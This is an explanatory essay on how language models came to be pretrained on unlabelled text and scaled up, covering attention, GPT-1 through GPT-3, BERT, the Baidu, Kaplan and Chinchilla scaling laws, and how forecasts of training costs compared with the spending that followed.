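For each token, the Transformer calculates three lists of numbers: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The query expresses what kind of token would be relevant, and the key expresses what kind of token this one is. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* is

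exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d)

Here qᵢ·kⱼ is a number that is large when the query and the key match, *d* is the length of the lists, and the sum in the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. The new description of token *i* is the weighted average of all the values. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large", the description of "it" can draw mainly on "trophy", however far apart the two words are. The network does this many times in parallel and in many layers. When the network predicts the next token, each token can draw only on those before it.

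The Transformer can compute every position in a sequence at once, so it suits graphics processors, which do many calculations simultaneously. On a standard test of English-to-French translation, it set a record for a single model after training for three and a half days on eight processors, using a small fraction of the compute needed for the best earlier systems. It learned from translated sentence pairs, a kind of labelled data, but the saving in compute also made it easier to train larger networks on more text.

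### GPT-1, BERT and GPT-2

OpenAI put the two ideas together in June 2018. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on labelled examples of each task. The model, now known as GPT-1, beat the best earlier systems on 9 of 12 tasks. It scored 86.5% at choosing the right ending for a short story, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier system.

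The full GPT-1 system averaged 74.7 over eight tasks, compared with 69.1 when a recurrent network replaced the Transformer and 59.9 when the Transformer was not pretrained. So the unlabelled books mattered more than the new design. Labels still mattered, though. On the smallest task, with 2,490 examples, GPT-1 did worse than an earlier system trained on several tasks together.

Four months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google introduced BERT, a Transformer trained to fill in hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. LeCun had described common sense in almost the same terms, as the ability to fill in the blanks. After fine-tuning, BERT set records on eleven tasks and scored 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1.

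In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They collected 8 million web pages by following Reddit links that had received at least three net votes, trained models of four sizes on the text, and tested them without fine-tuning.

| Model | Parameters | Unlabelled text | Labels used for a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron (2017) | about 80 million | 38 billion bytes of reviews | from a dozen |
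| GPT-1 (2018) | 117 million | over 7,000 books | 2,490 to about 550,000 |
| BERT, largest (2018) | about 345 million | about 3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | the full labelled sets |
| GPT-2, largest (2019) | 1.5 billion | 40 billion bytes of web pages | none |

On questions about a passage of text, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labelled examples. The best supervised system, built on BERT, was still far ahead. On the Winograd challenge, which uses sentences like the one about the trophy, GPT-2 got 70.7% right, seven points above the previous record. The researchers replaced the pronoun with each candidate and took the version to which GPT-2 gave the higher probability. LeCun had used the trophy sentence in his slides to illustrate the knowledge that machines would have to gain by observing how the world works, but GPT-2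 had trained only on text.

GPT-2 did poorly on many other tasks. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. Radford and his colleagues said it was far from usable for practical purposes. But the smallest model had answered less than 1% of the same questions, and scores on most tasks rose steadily with size. The largest model could also still have learned more from its training text. GPT-3 continued this approach with a larger model.

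### Why predicting text teaches other skills

A language model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying its predictions for each token, or equivalently by adding their logarithms:

log P(x₁ … xₙ) = Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Suppose a web page contains an English sentence, the words "in French", and then the translation. Next-token training rewards a model for predicting all of this text, whereas supervised translation training would reward it only for the translation. A model that predicted the whole page as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible, even though nobody had labeled the page as a translation exercise.

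Many web pages give a phrase and then its translation. GPT-2's training data included an article that gave the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its meaning in English. The researchers had tried to remove pages in other languages, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly a five-hundredth of what other work on translation without paired sentences had used. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 for French into English on BLEU, a measure of translation quality. GPT-3 later scored 33.7 when given one example. The same reasoning applies to questions followed by answers, or articles followed by summaries. To make GPT-2 summarise an article, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after it, which people on the internet write before a short version.

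The argument holds exactly only for a perfect predictor. A real model can greatly reduce its error with shortcuts, such as repeating common phrases. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, suggests why training larger models on more data reduces their reliance on shortcuts. Memorising a few sums is easier than learning to add, but the web contains more sums than a model can memorise, so beyond some point the easiest way to predict them is to add. This explanation is plausible and fits GPT-3's success at additions that did not appear in its training text, but nobody has proved it for language in general.

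In preliminary experiments with a simplified version of the problem, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. A model that learns to translate from incidental examples on web pages therefore needs a great many pages.

### Fewer labels, more data

These systems needed fewer labels but far more data, and much of the late-2010s discussion did not distinguish between labels and data. A million labelled examples is a lot because someone has to spend time labelling each one. Unlabelled examples take almost no human work to add, so it makes sense to use billions. The researchers who expected labels to become less important were right about where the training signal would come from. Anyone who inferred that datasets would shrink was wrong, though the inference looked natural because most datasets then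 in use consisted of labelled examples.

LeCun's cake analogy also needs qualifying. GPT-2 chooses each token from 50,257 possibilities, so each prediction carries at most 16 bits, hardly more than the label on an ImageNet picture. By his measure, text belongs with the icing. The number of predictions made up for this. At about four bytes per token, GPT-2's 40 billion bytes contain some 10 billion tokens, or at most about 160 billion bits, over 10,000 times the ImageNet total. Text also avoids the problem of the blurred ball. Because the model chooses from a fixed list of tokens, it can give "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, but there is no practical list of all possible video frames.

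The amount of training data was not the only thing that mattered, however. The sentiment network had trained on nearly as many bytes as GPT-2, but GPT-2 had about 19 times as many parameters, used a Transformer, and trained on text about almost every subject. The experiments do not separate the effects of these three differences.

LeCun's forecast was partly right. He correctly predicted that most learning would not need labels and that this would allow much larger networks. He was wrong about the kind of data, since text worked years before video, and about generative adversarial networks, which none of these systems used. He was also too cautious about timing, since OpenAI published GPT-1 while Ford was conducting his interviews, when LeCun still expected a breakthrough to be years away.

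### LeCun's objection to language models

LeCun would dispute part of that verdict, because he did not regard language models as the breakthrough he had meant. He told Ford that orangutans have a great deal of common sense and build tools without any language, so a whole component of intelligence has nothing to do with words. In his October slides, LeCun (2019) kept the cake analogy and renamed its largest layer self-supervised learning, but his example was still predicting video frames. He makes the same case in the abstract of *How Could Machines Learn as Efficiently as Animals and Humans?*, where he says that animals learn mostly by watching and occasionally acting, and that a good predictive model of the world lets them plan.

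LeCun is now trying to remove the blur in a different way. The network predicts an abstract description of a hidden part of a video rather than every pixel, so it can leave out details that nobody could foresee, such as the exact movement of leaves. EfficientZero had used a similar method in Atari games. Meta applied LeCun's version in V-JEPA 2, a video model it released in June 2025. After pretraining on unlabelled video and then training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the model could plan the movements of a robot arm that picked up and placed objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds models of this kind.

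The evidence of 2026 goes against the strong form of his objection. He had told Ford that there would be no significant progress until machines could learn by observation, as babies do. But OpenAI's models, still trained mostly on text, proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 and can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. His case is stronger for physical skills, where robots remain unreliable, and for learning new rules from pictures, which general models still did badly in May 2026. A fair test would give a video model and a language-based model the same few hours of practice on a robot and compare them on new tasks.

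Even if LeCun's approach succeeds in that test, it will not revive the hope of learning from less data. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake.

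## Baidu's learning curves and OpenAI's bet on scale

Language models had improved as researchers enlarged them and gave them more text, but that did not prove that enlarging them again would help. Greco and colleagues had little evidence when they reported in 2019 that progress was flattening. By then, researchers at Baidu, Google and MIT had produced much better evidence by measuring how error falls as data and networks grow.

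### Baidu's measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and seven colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, reported experiments in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained some of the best networks of the day on random portions of the training data, each about twice the size of the one before. For each portion, they looked for the network size that made the fewest mistakes on examples held back from training. The experiments took about 50 years of graphics processor time.

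In all four fields the error fell as a power law,

error = a × n^(−β)

where n is the amount of training data, and a and β are constants that have to come from experiment. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and β is its steepness. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−β). The last two columns of the table follow from β by arithmetic.

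| Task | Largest training set | β | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in images | 800 pictures in each of 1,000 categories | 0.309 | 49% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition | 11,940 hours of audio | 0.299 | 50% | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | 130 million tokens | 0.128 | 74% | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character | 4% of a billion-word collection | 0.094 | 81% | 1,600 times |
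| Predicting the next word | 40% of the same collection | 0.066 | 86% | 36,000 times |

Theory had suggested that β should be 0.5 or 1. Real networks learned more slowly, and language models were the slowest.

Hestness and colleagues divided a learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, as on ImageNet below about 25 pictures per category. In the power-law region that follows, each new example helps by a predictable amount. In the last region, the error reaches a floor, for instance because some labels are wrong or the input does not determine the answer. They reached that floor only on toy problems, not in any real application, so the most thorough measurement of 2017 contradicted the idea that the gains were about to run out.

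The Baidu results also suggest that an observer might have thought progress was flattening because a network of fixed size levels off as data grows. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million after about 860. The straight line continued only if the researchers enlarged the network along with the data, though by a smaller factor. For images, ten times the data needed about 3.7 times as many parameters.

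Hestness and his colleagues described progress in deep learning as a recipe with three parts: better network designs, more data and more compute. New designs often depended on "unreliable epiphany", whereas anyone with a budget could add data and compute and know roughly what they would get. A company could use the curves to estimate how much data and compute it needed to reach a given accuracy, and a researcher could treat a departure from the line as a sign of faulty training. When the word-predicting networks strayed from it at 10% of the collection, better settings closed most of the gap. The researchers stressed the need for faster computers because they had run out of memory on the largest datasets and some of their training runs had lasted six weeks.

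They also recommended comparing designs on small datasets. Within each field, all the designs they tried had nearly the same β, even quite different ones, so the design that did best on a small dataset should also do best on a large one.

### Google's 300 million pictures

In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) asked why image researchers still trained on about a million ImageNet pictures when processors and networks had grown so much. Most of the team worked at Google, which had a private collection of 300 million images. Software had labelled them using web pages and users' behaviour, and about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Hinton and two colleagues had introduced an earlier version of the collection, which Chollet had enlarged.

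Sun and colleagues pretrained a network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million of these pictures, then fine-tuned it to locate objects in photographs. Its score rose by a roughly equal amount each time the data tripled. Pretraining on both the full collection and ImageNet gave a score of 37.4, compared with 34.3 for ImageNet alone. Larger networks gained more from the extra data than small ones. The wrong labels did little harm, which the researchers thought promising for learning without labels. They also thought their results understated the value of data, since in two months on 50 processors they had completed only four of the ten passes they wanted to make.

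Sun's team called the improvement logarithmic, which puzzled the Baidu researchers, who had consistently found power laws. When β × ln n is small, n^(−β) is approximately 1 − β × ln n, so a shallow power law looks logarithmic over a limited range, and four data points are too few to distinguish the two.

The Google paper also records what researchers believed. Several were asked privately, and nearly all expected a much larger dataset to help, with the benefit shrinking as it grew. They were right, because under a power law each further gain takes ten times as much data as the last. People who saw diminishing returns and people who saw a dependable straight line could be looking at the same curve. They disagreed about whether the next tenfold increase was worth paying for.

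Two years later, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, combined data and network size in one formula. Leaving out a correction for networks that are still guessing, it is

error = a × n^(−α) + b × p^(−β) + c

where p is the number of parameters and c is the floor. If only the data grow, the middle term stays where it is and the curve levels off, as it did for Baidu's small speech networks. If only the network grows, the first term stays put, which fits the Atari agents that had 100,000 moves to learn from and gained nothing from an enormous network.

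Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image collections and three text collections. They fitted it to small networks trained on part of the data, then used it to predict the error of the full-sized versions. On ImageNet and a large set of Wikipedia articles, they predicted the final error to within about 5% using networks with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data. By the end of 2019, a laboratory could use cheap experiments to estimate the result of an expensive one.

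### When small experiments rank methods wrongly

Baidu's advice to compare designs on small datasets is safe only if the designs have the same β. All the designs in its study were general-purpose neural networks, but the debate over the data-efficiency thesis was about whether methods with a lot of built-in structure would beat general ones.

Here is an invented example. One method has strong built-in structure and an error of 0.3 × n^(−0.1). A general method starts out much worse but learns faster from each increase in data, with an error of 3 × n^(−0.3). They are equal when

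0.3 × n^(−0.1) = 3 × n^(−0.3), so n^0.2 = 10, so n = 100,000

| Training examples | Error of the structured method | Error of the general method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 37.8% |
| 10,000 | 11.9% | 18.9% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% | 4.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 6.0% | 2.4% |

A researcher with 10,000 examples would correctly report that the structured method works better, but would be wrong to expect the same at a million. The researcher could avoid this mistake without collecting more data. Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the structured method's error falls by a fifth and the general method's by half, so anyone who measured both methods at both sizes could see the lead shrinking and estimate where it would disappear.

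The numbers in the example above are invented, but the one-shot test with written characters gave similar results. When Lake and his colleagues raised the number of training alphabets from five to 30, the error rate of their pen-stroke program fell from 4.2% to 3.3%, and that of an ordinary network fell from 23.2% to 13.5%. If both error rates follow power laws, the exponents are about 0.13 and 0.30. Two points cannot establish a power law, and the program was still far ahead at 30 alphabets, but the network was improving faster with extra data. *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites published cases in language processing, including a 2017 study of translation in which neural networks lost to an older statistical method on small collections of text and won on large ones.

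The learning curves of two methods need not cross. If both methods have the same β, the one that does better on small datasets does better at every size, and a general method may reach its error floor before it catches up. Only measurements at several dataset sizes can show which case applies, and most published comparisons of the period used just one.

### OpenAI's scaling laws

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) reported the same kind of measurement for the Transformer. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who worked with OpenAI. The team trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text.

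They measured each model's loss in nats. At each position in a test text, they took the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct next token, then averaged the results. A loss of 2 nats means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

The loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities, the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, when the other two weren't limiting it. The model's shape hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of a model with 48 narrower layers. The team compared its formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. Recurrent networks did as well as Transformers on tokens near the start of a text but worse on later ones.

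*The Scaling Hypothesis* uses a version of the compute law fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller siblings:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 in total. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 10%, because 10^(−0.048) is 0.895. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so its predicted loss is 1.73. With a thousand times more compute, the predicted loss would be 1.24, and the typical probability assigned to the right token would rise from 18% to 29%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times the compute.

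Stated like this, the return on compute looks dismal, but it was attractive because it was dependable. GPT-3 extended the trend by a factor of 100 in compute, and Brown and colleagues found at most a slight departure from the line. The essay overstates the gain when it describes GPT-3's loss as half that of GPT-2, because its figure of 3.3 for GPT-2 is in bits. In nats it is about 2.3, so the loss fell by about a quarter. That was still enough to separate a model that could barely translate from one that could learn new tasks from a few examples.

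Kaplan and colleagues also used the laws to recommend how to spend a compute budget. Because larger models reached a given loss with fewer tokens, they advised putting most of any extra compute into model size. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Some of the people who did most to establish scaling therefore thought it would need relatively little additional data, a view surprisingly similar to the data-efficiency thesis.

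They also noticed that the advice could not hold for ever, because the data grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually drop below the lowest loss possible with that much text. They expected the laws to fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that a model of that size might have extracted all the reliable information in text. GPT-3's training compute was already within a factor of three of that compute limit.

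### The Chinchilla correction

The advice on data was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses with a formula of the same form as Rosenfeld's:

loss = E + A / p^α + B / n^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, since text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters p and too few training tokens n. Compute is about 6 × p × n, so for a fixed amount of compute, a model twice the size can train on only half as much text. The best choice balances the two penalties, and if the exponents α and β are about equal, p and n should both grow as the square root of compute. Ten times the compute should then go to a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. The fitted formula had model size growing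 as compute to the power 0.46 and data as compute to the power 0.54, and two other methods of estimation gave almost exactly 0.5 for each. Kaplan's figures were 0.73 and 0.27.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of the difference to how Kaplan's team had trained its models. Training normally adjusts the weights in large steps at first and in ever smaller steps towards the end, and the small final steps improve the loss considerably. Kaplan's team trained every model on the same schedule, with a fixed number of tokens, and used losses recorded along the way. A model that had processed only a little text therefore looked worse than it should have, because it had not yet reached the small steps. Many of the models also had under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

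Hoffmann's team tested this directly. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On an exam covering 57 academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and it needed much less compute to run than Gopher. The test compared only one pair of large models, but the result fits a trend across hundreds of smaller ones. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication attempt from 2024, questions how precisely that trend is known and disputes the team's confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455.

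Chinchilla also removed most of the reason to expect an early breakdown. With Kaplan's own exponents, the lowest loss the data allow falls as C^(−0.03) under the old recipe, much more slowly than the predicted C^(−0.05). If the data instead grow as the square root of compute, that limit falls as C^(−0.0475), close to the prediction.

This led to a practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, and many laboratories now deliberately use far more tokens per parameter because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. The correction further weakened the data-efficiency thesis, since it meant that a larger model could not make up for a lack of data.

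### What the laws leave out

A scaling law predicts a language model's average loss over all tokens. It doesn't predict when the model will gain particular abilities, which are what people use the model for, or which ones it will gain.

A model can gain an ability that every reader would notice while its average loss hardly changes. Suppose, to adapt an example from *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that one token in a thousand is a "he" or "she" that only the earlier text can settle. A model that guesses between the two has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on those tokens, and a model that always works it out has a loss near zero. The difference in the average is 0.0007. Kaplan's team estimated that retraining the same model from a different random start changes its loss by about 0.02, nearly thirty times as much.

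Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in the loss might conceal what look like sudden changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth does not reveal the technologies behind it. GPT-3's jump in two-digit addition soon provided an example, since nothing in the scaling law had indicated it. The essay's answer to whether anyone had predicted, in numbers, where such abilities would appear is "Not that I know of."

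Forecasters have since narrowed the gap between predicting loss and predicting test scores. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes using small models to learn first how loss depends on compute, then how scores on existing tests depend on loss. The forecast covered a 10,000-fold increase in compute and only slightly underestimated the finished model's scores. But the second step works only if the small models' scores already change with loss. If they all score at chance, there is no relationship to extend. The method also can't forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

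The scaling laws therefore gave OpenAI good reason to expect a lower loss from a larger model, but it had less reason to expect that a lower loss would bring valuable new abilities.

### OpenAI's decision

OpenAI's published work shows a series of steps rather than a single decision, and two people connect most of them. Ilya Sutskever was one of the two students who won the ImageNet contest with Hinton in 2012, and in 2017 he co-authored the paper on the sentiment neuron. Dario Amodei was the first author of a 2016 paper on Deep Speech 2, Baidu's speech recogniser. Hestness's team noted that in that paper the system's errors fell as a power law when it was trained on more audio. Amodei had therefore seen this kind of learning curve before he joined OpenAI.

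Amodei and Sutskever both co-wrote the GPT-2 paper of February 2019, in which scores already rose with model size. The scaling laws paper came eleven months later. Amodei guided that project, and Sutskever commented on drafts. Tom Brown, who worked on the Transformer code for those experiments, was first author of the GPT-3 paper in May 2020. Since GPT-2 came first, the scaling laws cannot have started OpenAI's bet on scale. They made the next step less risky, because OpenAI could estimate GPT-3's loss before paying to train it.

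Even so, the jump to GPT-3 was large. Some researchers had taken the LAMBADA results as a case against using more hardware and data. Brown and colleagues replied that this approach still looked promising.

Sutskever's explanation was as much about temperament as science. In 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* quoted him as saying that most people in machine learning had not believed large networks could be trained. Once data and compute were available, he said, the missing ingredient was the "conviction that if you take the right stuff, which already exists", and add enough of both, it will work. He was describing the revival of neural networks in general, but his account also fits what OpenAI did next. However, he was a participant who turned out to be right, so he is not the best judge of why, and the same conviction would have looked like stubbornness if the scaling trend had broken at ten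 billion parameters.

OpenAI began as a non-profit without a wealthy parent company. The essay argues that OpenAI changed its legal form for this reason, to raise money for more compute. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that having less compute than its rivals kept OpenAI "small and focused".

### Why Baidu and Google waited

Baidu and Google had much the same evidence two years earlier, and Google had invented the Transformer. Their reasons for betting less heavily on scale than OpenAI have to be inferred from their publications and outsiders' views.

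Baidu's study gave a company that sells products little reason to start with language. The researchers wanted to improve accuracy at a known cost, and by their figures speech and images were the best investments, because ten times the data halved the error there. Halving the loss of a word-predicting model would have taken 36,000 times the data. They concluded that language models would need far more data to improve significantly, and did not ask what else a model might learn to do as it improved. Their networks were recurrent, so larger ones were also slow to train. Some of Baidu's expertise reached OpenAI through Heewoo Jun, one of the nine researchers, who later co-wrote an OpenAI paper on scaling laws beyond text (cited in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, 2024).

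Sun's team at Google had urged image researchers to collect larger datasets, but its finding that "modest performance improvements are still possible for exponential increases of the data" was a weak argument for spending a great deal of money. The improvements were in existing tasks, such as finding objects in photographs, and nothing qualitatively new appeared at 300 million pictures.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* argues more bluntly that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, money and people, but did not believe in scaling. On this view, Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on something so speculative, while DeepMind thought general intelligence would require inventing many separate algorithms, and used compute to search for them. The essay is an outsider's reading, written just after GPT-3 had appeared to prove OpenAI right, and it probably exaggerates the difference between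 the labs. Google had already trained a language model with 11 billion parameters, Nvidia one with 8.3 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. These companies knew that larger models were better and enlarged theirs gradually. OpenAI made a larger jump because it thought scale mattered most, and that put it ahead by perhaps two years.

The lead did not last much longer than that. The essay had doubted that GPT-3 would set off an arms race, but by the time Hoffmann's paper came out in March 2022, Google had LaMDA with 137 billion parameters, DeepMind had Gopher, and Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion. All three models were trained on 300 billion tokens or fewer, so the companies that had been slow to accept the case for scale had also copied its main mistake of using too little data for the size of the model.

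## Two predicted limits: training cost and the supply of text

The companies that followed OpenAI could enlarge their models because they could pay for the compute. Several well-informed people had expected them to run out of money, and others later expected them to run out of text. Either shortage would have forced the field to get better results from fewer resources, as the data-efficiency thesis had recommended.

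### Ten times a year

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated how much calculation had gone into training some of the best-known systems. Where a paper described a network fully, the researchers counted the operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of processors by their speed, the days of training and a typical rate of use, about a third. Two processors trained AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so its total is

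2 × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.006 petaflop/s-days

Training AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned only from self-play, took about 300,000 times as much computation in 2017 as training the image classifier AlexNet had in 2012. The computation used in the largest training runs had therefore doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years.

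OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. The researchers accepted that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought growth could continue for several more years "if sufficient economic incentive exists".

### The case that nobody could pay

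Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out when the limit would arrive. Compute per run was growing tenfold a year, while the price of a calculation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. He assumed that no company could spend more than $20 billion on one run, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on all research and development in a year. That is 2,000 times as much, or 3.3 factors of ten:

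3.3 × (1.1 to 1.4 years) ≈ 3.6 to 4.6 years

Companies would therefore reach the ceiling in 2022 or early 2023. The US government could keep up for five or six years if it spent 1% of national income on a single training run, about the share it once spent on the atomic bomb. Even chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years.

Jerome Pesenti, Facebook's vice president of AI, made a similar argument in public. In July 2019, according to VentureBeat (2019), he said that more compute still brought gains and that Facebook would keep adding it, but more slowly, "because you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". By December he was firmer, telling Wired that a top experiment might cost seven figures but would not reach nine or ten, because "it's not possible, nobody can afford that" (Becker's Hospital Review, *Facebook VP*). He expected the field to hit a wall,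 and thought in many ways it already had.

Pesenti accepted that scaling worked. In another part of the interview, which Fudzilla (2019) reproduces, he said that larger networks tend to behave better and solve broader tasks. He objected to the cost, and proposed getting more out of the compute people already had.

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeated the calculation using cloud prices. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million on Google's chips running at full speed, but they thought $4.6 million was probably closer to the truth. They then extended OpenAI's trend.

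| Date | Cost of the largest run if the 2018 trend had continued | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | GPT-3, $1.65 million at the same prices |
| End of 2021 | over $450 million | – |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | about $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, at the same share of the economy |
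| June 2026 | more than $20 trillion | The entire US economy |

If the price of compute halved every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend had to break within two to three years, if it had not already done so. They also expected a shortage of chips and difficulty coordinating thousands of them. Progress would then depend more on better algorithms and on specialized models such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

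### What training cost instead

The trend had already broken. GPT-3 used just under twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had used almost three years earlier. The forum post *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* pointed out that the compute used in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the old trend would have produced about ten doublings.

Growth then resumed at a slower pace. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found in 2022 that compute had doubled about every six months since deep learning began. For leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a fivefold increase per year. Most of this came from spending. The cost of a training run has risen about 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on chips has bought about 49% more performance each year:

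3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

The largest training run whose size is publicly known is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. From xAI's rather vague statements, Epoch AI estimates that it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $490 million at about $2 an hour. The run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5.8 million petaflop/s-days. On the 2018 trend, a run of that size was due in the autumn of 2022, almost three years earlier. At the prices Lohn and Musser used, the Grok 4 run would have cost $2.6 billion.

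So Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that tenfold annual growth could not last, and so was Pesenti in July 2019. But his December forecast failed quickly. Sam Altman said that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had cost more than $100 million, a nine-figure sum. Estimates that spread the price of the chips over their working life put GPT-4 lower, at about $40 million. On that basis, Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars.

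None of these estimates yet puts a single run at ten figures, so half of Pesenti's forecast has held. But a final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went on the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Pesenti was talking about experiments, and by 2024 a company could afford to spend ten figures on them in a year.

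### Budgets that followed results

Carey based his ceiling on what Amazon and Google were spending in 2017, and Pesenti judged by what companies would pay for an experiment in 2019. Both treated the budget as fixed, but somebody would pay for the next model as long as each one did something valuable that the previous one could not.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, leading language models soon had hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue, and that Nvidia's sales of AI chips grew more than fourfold in 2023. It also reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) found that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion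 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The large technology companies raised their budgets too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts the 2026 capital spending of five companies at up to $828 billion. That includes $220 billion from Amazon and up to $205 billion from Alphabet, Google's parent. Each is about ten times Carey's ceiling, though the comparison is rough because that ceiling was for research and these figures are for buildings and equipment. Facebook, now called Meta, plans to spend up to $145 billion. Pesenti has since left the company. In a later interview with Weights & Biases, he said he was excited by the progress of large language models but skeptical of the term "artificial general intelligence".

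Carey had mentioned that large economic gains from AI might justify further investment, and OpenAI had made its own forecast conditional on economic incentive. Neither could have known in 2018 that a better text predictor would earn money. The cost argument would have been sound if larger models had been only slightly better at existing tasks.

### Could cost still stop scaling?

Revenue does not yet cover the spending. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year while its quarterly loss grew from $12.1 billion to $23.3 billion. Rubio-Licht attributes most of the loss to computing costs, but revenue was larger than the compute bill that You reports, so other expenses must also have been large. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years.

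According to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026), Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed that much to data centers, leases and energy. Four of the five companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez lists spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than their operations brought in. On October 30, Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of the spending. Companies that raise their budgets because they expect good results can cut them if the results disappoint.

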